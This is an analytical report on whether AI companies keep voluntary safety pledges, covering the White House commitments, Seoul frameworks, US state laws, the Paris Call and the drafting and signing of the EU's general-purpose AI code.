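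CAICT's report gives Graylin some support. It uses Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to illustrate how a company can set basic safety limits, but its example for frontier risks is OpenAI. CAICT works closely with Chinese developers and would presumably have preferred a Chinese example if it had known a good one. Government institutions may not have been pushing companies very hard either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

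Zhipu is the best evidence against treating all Chinese labs alike. It has published a safety framework, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compared eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that no other corporate leader from them had signed. No Chinese rule required Zhang to sign. In July 2025, a co-founder of StepFun, another Chinese start-up, signed a statement calling for safety assurances from developers and red lines that others could verify. Signing a statement is easy, but these signatures suggest that both signatories think about safety even when no regulator asks them to.

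Triolo left the same conference more optimistic than Graylin. He saw a major change in Chinese thinking since 2025 and wrote that Shanghai AI Lab no longer treats safety mainly as content moderation or compliance. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly described public institutions that evaluate models, while Graylin described the companies that sell them.

Compliance also motivates Western companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five Western developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. A company that acts because of a deadline may still do useful work, but whether it has internalised safety norms depends on what it does about risks that no regulator is checking.

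Graylin's contacts described Chinese regulators as concerned mainly with information security and content, so weapons misuse and loss of control were not among their main concerns until recently. If Chinese labs had internalised a broad safety norm, they should have been working on these risks anyway. Graylin's testimony suggests that most were doing little, though Zhipu was a partial exception.

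It is harder to tell whether the developers' more recent measures were voluntary, because official priorities have started to change. Concordia AI reported in early September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks, and TC260's new framework followed within days. Companies that restrict cyber abilities or stage a release after such signals may be preparing for the next round of mandatory tests. Zhipu published its framework by November 2025, well before those signals, so it is better evidence of a voluntary choice than anything Chinese developers did in autumn 2026.

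## Voluntary pledges to the White House and at the Seoul summit

American companies signed a safety pledge 17 months before Chinese companies did. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. These companies publish much more about themselves than the Chinese signatories do, so researchers have been able to grade each one.

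### The eight White House commitments

Officials negotiated the commitments with the companies in private. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023, and two months later the White House published a three-page text without consulting the public on the wording. Without earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell what officials first asked for or what the companies persuaded them to drop.

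One change is visible because the White House issued the text twice. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leaders could have signed it without ever releasing a model it covered. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

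The table lists the commitments with the average score that Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies on each.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts look for dangerous behaviour, including help with weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
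| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders | 17% |
| Reports from outsiders | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | Label or watermark artificial sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Study bias and privacy, protect children and empower safety teams | 55% |
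| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 35% |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies said they intended to keep all eight commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check compliance.

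### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's bug bounty programme covers its AI systems. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the pledge's undefined phrase "protecting children". Meta earned that point by working with child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

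The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The 92% score for marking AI-generated content overstates the industry's compliance. Half of the companies did not develop models that produce sound or images, and most of these got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did develop such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result on any commitment.

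Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The paper's summary gives the average as 17% and its results section gives 23%, but either figure would be the lowest. The figures differ because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table of results.

The scores measure disclosure, so a zero here does not mean that a company's weights were easy to steal. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to disclose anything, and they have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail. That reason does not apply to bug bounties, which are useless unless outsiders know about them, yet eight companies scored zero there too.

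One of the 30 questions was whether a company gave its trust and safety team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which bears directly on whether companies had internalised the pledge. Only Google and Inflection passed, because they had published evidence that safety assessments were part of their launch process and that their teams could block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest total scores but failed this question. They may have given their teams such authority without saying so publicly, but their high totals are not evidence that they did.

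### Participation, selection or size

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Four of the July signatories founded the forum that same month. A supporter of industry participation might conclude that companies that helped negotiate the pledge and then kept meeting to discuss safety took it more seriously.

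But the two comparisons involve almost the same companies. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum, and they are its only members in the study. The seventh, Inflection, is the only case that separates early signing from forum membership. It scored 37%, below the September average, despite signing early, but it is a poor test because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

The forum may have helped its members a little. It publishes technical reports partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments. Companies also earned credit on one of the 30 questions for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, which in practice mostly meant the forum. That question accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members.

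Larger companies did not always score higher. Apple and Nvidia, then among the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13% and 50%, while the far smaller Anthropic scored 80%. The type of business seems to matter more than size. All six forum members build large general-purpose models, which are the subject of the pledge, whereas a company like Adobe had less to test and report. But this is only part of the explanation, because Cohere also builds such models and scored 43%.

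Selection is the most likely reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' practices already fitted the commitments. Lack of time is a weak explanation, since the September group had more than 15 months to publish evidence. However, the study cannot show whether the pledge changed what any company did, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed and the study includes no similar companies that refused to sign. Partly to settle this question, Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they have done about each promise.

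### Who kept the Seoul promise to publish

Governments had also collected pledges at international summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

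At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported. Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese start-ups joined later, bringing the total to 20.

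Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six had not: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories. However, the Future of Life Institute had credited one of the Chinese companies, Zhipu, with a framework the month before. The other two signatories had published less relevant documents. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

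The pledge probably caused some companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge did not cause those. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven had published one by December 2025. Several, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, did so in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. No law required a framework then, so the summit deadline is the obvious explanation. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had only a draft that month and finished it in August.

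### What the frameworks contained

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and took marks off for vague promises, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

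The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped the company write its framework. Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
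| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns use different scales, so the lower figures on the right do not mean that companies got worse. The companies' ranking is more informative, with OpenAI and Anthropic leading on both pledges and Nvidia and Cohere trailing on both. This suggests that the differences come from the companies rather than from either pledge, which again points to selection. But both studies give companies higher scores for writing things down, so the leaders may simply have better-staffed policy departments.

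The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where the combined best answers would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audit, although banks and airlines already have internal auditors and risk committees that AI companies could copy.

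The frameworks were strongest on who decides whether to release a model, and ten companies scored at least 50% for this. They were much weaker on the grounds for refusing release. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which it could do by stating the number of deaths or the economic damage it considers intolerable. Most described unacceptable harm with words like "severe". The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Nine companies scored zero for looking for risks not already on their lists.

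Companies also do not always keep the promises in their frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

### How companies loosened their promises

xAI's final framework was weaker than its draft. The February draft had committed the company to letting outside testers attack its safeguards, and the August version dropped this. In several places "would" became "may". xAI also removed specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, one month after releasing Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. A draft is not a binding promise, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. But xAI did not clearly explain the changes, and their timing suggests that it removed a limit just as the limit began to matter.

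Google DeepMind's third version, also from 2025, was vaguer than its second in several places. The second version gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the third refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. The third also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Most importantly, it allows the company to justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. If several developers reason this way, each can point to the others to justify releasing a slightly more dangerous model than the last. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes either, but they also found that Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk areas they looked for.

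Anthropic made the most significant change and explained it at length. Version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026, removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. The new version also added regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap.

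This argument is reasonable, and it was not new, since Anthropic's 2025 policy already said that the company might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. But the old commitment mattered because it did not depend on competitors. A roadmap describes what a company plans to do, and a risk report may reveal a danger, but neither obliges anyone to stop. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks a company can't mitigate, which made no exception for what rivals were doing. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the 12, so it was the signatory most likely to keep a difficult promise alone. It deserves credit for being open about the change, but it dropped its promise to pause.

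### From pledges to state law

Three months after promising in Seoul to write safety frameworks, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have made safety plans binding. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

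A company that opposes a bill may still accept the norm behind it but distrust the people who would enforce it, so the companies' later positions are better evidence of whether they accept the norm. In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, which relied mainly on transparency and met weaker resistance. Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that without a common rule, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This had already started to happen. Anthropic also already published most of what the bill required, so the law would require fewer changes from it than from some rivals. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by signing the EU's code or by agreeing to federal testing.

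SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights, the subject on which companies had disclosed least under the White House pledge. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their promises without explanation, which would now break the law.

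Companies can still loosen their promises under the law because each writes its own framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The risk of a fine gives lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and Stelling and colleagues considered it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. Keeping two documents could let a company put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them carries no fine.

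The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and industry groups lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines and brought the Act closer to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

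Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The audits could provide evidence of whether companies do what their documents describe, which Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues lacked. The record of Responsible Care suggests that much will depend on whether auditors examine the models and safeguards or only the paperwork.

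Legislators in California and New York dropped the provisions that would have exposed companies to lawsuits over harm or let a state block a release. The remaining duties are mainly to publish and report, which the leading developers had largely accepted already. The laws do require more of companies like Mistral that signed in Seoul and published nothing, if they are large enough to be covered.

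### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Companies have continued to sign voluntary pledges. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories had six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). A list the next day also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

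The Call goes beyond most of the frameworks by committing developers to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or when only their own staff are using it. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare.

The Call is less firm about checking. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), first commits everyone to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The clause on developers then says only that they will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that currently allows no outside testing could argue that this is its existing practice. The text sets no deadline and names no one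 to monitor compliance. The French and Dutch governments' versions include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are weaker still. They grew out of a September meeting between King Charles III and AI leaders, after which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities. It is unclear whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles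 on AI* (2026) says only that they contributed.

Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Ditchley states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that no body checks whether companies follow the principles. The accountability principle includes a fairly concrete suggestion that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in major decisions, such as those about their health or a court case. Researchers could at least check whether people have that option, but they could not test compliance with the first principle, that AI is an essential engine of human progress, because no company could break it.

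## How the EU's general-purpose AI code was drafted and who signed it

No law backed the promises that companies made to the White House and in Seoul. The EU's GPAI Code is also voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is legally binding. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini) must obey the Act, even if it refuses to sign the code.

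### What the AI Act left to the code

With some exceptions for open-source models, the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. But the Act does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or when outsiders must check the results.

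Legislators left these questions open partly for lack of time. They added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT, and the European standards bodies would have needed years to write detailed standards. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy had also called for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The final Act provided for a code but allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready in time.

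Following the code does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", which would require the Commission to assume that the provider was obeying the AI Act unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Act lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to "demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists, but it attaches the presumption only to harmonised standards, as the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* confirms. The European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models when the code came out. According to the final code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could find that a company had broken the Act even though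 it had followed every measure in the code. Descriptions of the code often overstate its legal effect. *Regulating AI Agents* and *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, for example, both state that following it gives a provider the presumption.

Signing still has practical benefits. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. It also says the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, will assume good faith if a new signatory needs time to carry out every measure. Companies that do not sign must explain how their own methods satisfy the Act, and may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

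These benefits make a signature weak evidence that a company has internalised the code. A company that disliked every measure might still sign to avoid the extra questions.

### Thirteen experts and nearly 1,000 participants

The AI Office chose 13 unpaid experts to chair four working groups and draft the general-purpose AI code, whereas platforms and advertisers had written the EU's first disinformation code themselves. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within the company. Unlike a European standards committee, which has to seek consensus, the experts could adopt a rule that most companies opposed.

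The process began with a public consultation, which drew nearly 430 submissions, and an opening meeting on 30 September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November, and participants had two weeks to comment on its 36 pages. The second draft followed on 19 December and was nearly twice as long. The third came out on 11 March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the Act's duties took effect.

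The speed makes the drafts harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warns that the chairs may have left a passage unchanged only because they had not dealt with it yet. An unchanged clause therefore does not prove that they had considered and rejected a request to change it.

Companies that develop models could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly submitted written comments and attended large online meetings, although they could ask the chairs for a private conversation.

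The AI Office also had a strong influence. It organised the process, gave the chairs legal advice and kept for itself the sensitive task of designing the form on which providers summarise their training data. The form is separate from the code, so a company cannot avoid it by refusing to sign the code.

The chairs need the AI Office's written permission to reveal details of the drafting before July 2030. Most of the public evidence about who changed what therefore comes from the drafts, companies' lobbying papers and interviews with participants.

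### What changed between the drafts

The table follows four provisions from the third draft to the final code.

| Provision | Third draft | What companies asked for | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by outside experts | Required for models with systemic risk | Make it optional | Required in specific circumstances |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Moved from the mandatory list of risks to an optional one | This change, after the second draft | Not on the mandatory list |
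| Harmful manipulation | On the mandatory list of risks | Move it to an optional list | Still on the mandatory list |
| Whistleblowing | Companies should set up channels for it | No known request | Refers to an existing EU law |

The first draft included a measure on assessment by independent experts. techUK (2025), a British trade association, noted that the third draft still required companies to use such experts for models with systemic risk. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing and that few qualified evaluators exist.

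The paper proposed that the code merely encourage external evaluation, and only when the model posed risks that existing models did not, the company lacked enough in-house expertise, and it could find a qualified evaluator. A company like Google or OpenAI could nearly always have argued that it had enough expertise, so the proposal would have exempted the developers of many of the most powerful models.

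The chairs did not require external evaluations for every model. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, reports that the final code requires them under specific circumstances. That is still firmer than the Paris Call, whose signatories agreed only to support outside evaluators where appropriate.

The companies had more success in changing the rules on discrimination. The second draft listed some risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model had to assess and others that providers could choose to consider. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the optional group. The third draft made that change.

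The chairs justified the optional category by saying that other parts of the AI Act, and laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, were better suited to dealing with these risks (quoted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025, by the digital rights group CDT). Their argument is reasonable, since discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model. CDT replied that existing laws do not cover the risks that come from the models themselves. A company that builds a biased model may know far more about the bias than an employer who uses the model.

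The companies asked for a specific change, and it appeared in the next draft. This is good evidence that they had some influence, although the legal argument, rather than pressure, may have persuaded the chairs.

Their influence had limits. The industry paper also proposed removing harmful manipulation from the mandatory list, on the grounds that it depends more on the finished product than on the model. The final code kept it there, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Companies also wanted different things. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, welcomed several changes to the third draft in its response, *EU AI Act*, but still objected to the mandatory list, as it had since the first draft.

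Civil society groups regained some of what they had lost on other risks. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that providers must now look beyond the four named risks and identify any others that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Discrimination could qualify, but only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant, widespread effect. The provider is the first to judge this, so a company that thinks its model's bias is not a systemic risk can leave it out. It is hard to tell whether campaigners won this change or the chairs would have made it anyway.

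The code's protections for whistleblowers became weaker during drafting. The first draft had a separate measure on protecting employees who report problems, but Prović notes that the final code only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which probably does not cover staff in the United States. Most of the leading signatories are American, so many of the people who could reveal that a company had skipped a test may be unprotected. The industry paper contains no request for this change, and it is unclear who requested it.

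The code's public transparency rules also disappointed campaigners. CAIDP, an American group that works on AI policy, complained that the third draft required providers to publish only their contact details and made anything meaningful about their data and models optional. The industry paper welcomed the transparency section's closer fit with the Act but proposed giving less detail, such as a range for the amount of training data instead of an exact number. Under the final code, companies give detailed documents to the AI Office, but the public gets only high-level information about safety frameworks and risk assessments, which will make it hard for researchers to judge compliance.

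The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly allows exceptions to this requirement. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

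A participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies fought hardest over copyright. Early drafts would have made them investigate the copyright status of datasets they got from others. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and it replaced a ban on uses that infringe copyright with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the final copyright chapter still restricts the collection of pirated material from the web and requires companies to respect authors' refusals.

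According to the same guide, the final code also contains less detail about what a safety framework must cover. The industry paper had called for a simpler text, but the chairs had been trying to simplify the code anyway. Simplification can cut repetition without weakening the code, or it can cut the details that would let a regulator prove a violation.

### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that companies got these changes because the process favoured them. Of the companies reportedly invited to the provider workshops, 15 were American, nearly half the total. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend, and participants said nobody sent them the minutes. In the larger meetings they had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered, and they could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after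 the third draft, where they learned that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes and propaganda, left the process.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but the other participants' majority was of little use to them because they could not speak.

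Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in which the chairs listed provider workshops as one way they would collect feedback.

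A better defence of the workshops is that the Act invites providers to help draw up codes, while it says that civil society and academics may support the process. Providers must also carry out the measures, and they know most about how their models work. This justifies separate technical meetings, but not keeping the minutes from everyone else. If other participants had known what companies said was impossible, independent engineers could have checked whether the companies were right.

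Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote on 30 June that, in the last weeks of drafting, a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at a nonprofit. They did not name the companies or identify any clause that changed as a result. If they are right, the companies could comment on wording that nobody else could see or challenge.

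The campaigners also objected to the three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model developers. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants mainly organised meetings, but sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Any summaries could have left out inconvenient arguments, though there is no evidence that this happened.

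The Commission faced opposing political pressures. Fortune (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had helped shape the Act feared that lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration would dilute it. In a letter quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), MEPs called the narrowing of the rules "dangerous, undemocratic". A month later, the American government sent the Commission a letter criticising the code as too burdensome.

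Opinions of the final text were more favourable. Leading MEPs said it kept the core protections despite intense lobbying. Prović considers it more prescriptive than earlier international frameworks because it specifies which risks companies must test for, when to test and how to document the results. She works at the AI Office, so she is not neutral, but anyone can check this point against the text. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) praised the process as transparent and inclusive, but also asked how regulators should handle lobbying by such powerful companies.

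The critics and supporters disagree partly because they compare the code with different documents. The code is weaker than its second draft on discrimination and copyright, but stronger than the Seoul commitments on testing and documentation. Companies could therefore have weakened the code even though it still requires more of them than any earlier pledge did.

Capture remains a longer-term risk. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, argue that EU policy gives large technology companies a growing role in carrying out the rules meant to govern them. Signatories have also stayed involved since the code was published, through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Companies that lost an argument during the drafting may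 be able to raise it again in the taskforce as a question of interpretation.

### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic and France's Mistral signed too. By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. The large American developers all remained. No Chinese company was on the list, not even Zhipu, which had signed the Seoul commitments.

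Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign. In a confidential paper in early 2025, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. The third and final drafts did contain significant changes, several of them in the direction companies wanted, but Meta still refused in July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code's "over-reach" would "throttle" the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe.

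Google signed despite making a similar complaint. Kent Walker, one of its senior executives, warned that the code risked slowing AI development and deployment in Europe. The two companies' public objections therefore do not explain why only one of them signed. They may have disagreed about how much trouble the AI Office would cause a company that stayed out. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that American companies threatened not to sign as a show of support for their government's opposition to European rules. The American government accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

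xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it obeys the Act on transparency and copyright. The Commission's list does not give the company's reasons. Avoiding the copyright chapter fits the industry's general resistance on that subject, but xAI also gave up the transparency chapter, whose main requirement is to fill in a documentation form. Its choice is not proof of a special commitment to safety either, since it loosened its own safety promises at about the same time.

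The Commission accepted this partial signature, which makes the code less of a negotiated compromise than it appears. When negotiating a single text, a company might accept strict rules on copyright in return for looser ones on testing. If it can then sign one chapter and decline the others, it can keep the looser testing rules without accepting the strict copyright rules.

Companies could take part in the drafting without promising to sign the code. Apple, Hugging Face and SoftBank were on the reported list for the provider workshops, but none appears among the signatories. Some of these companies may not need the code, because the Act's duties depend on which models a company offers in the EU. Meta does offer models that fall under these duties. It could argue for weaker rules, benefit if the Commission later applied those rules to everyone, and still refuse to sign.

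Companies' freedom to refuse to sign also strengthened their position during the drafting. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the large developers didn't sign, so officials wanted to give them enough to secure their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati likewise complained that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed. The Commission could threaten to give the code "general validity" across the EU or to write common rules, but both options required further legal steps and the deadline was close.

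Meta's refusal to sign counts against the strongest version of the capture argument, because Meta would have had less reason to reject a text that the companies controlled. It also counts against the idea that participation alone leads companies to accept a rule. Meta may have reacted like the Vietnamese firms that complied less when they thought the government was unresponsive. But declining a voluntary code is not the same as breaking the law, and one company is too few to test the theory.

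The signatures do not prove that participation produces compliance. The leading signatories already had safety frameworks, so much of the safety chapter asked them to formalise and extend what they were already doing, which is the same selection effect. There is also no comparison group, because nearly every major Western developer had the chance to take part in the drafting.

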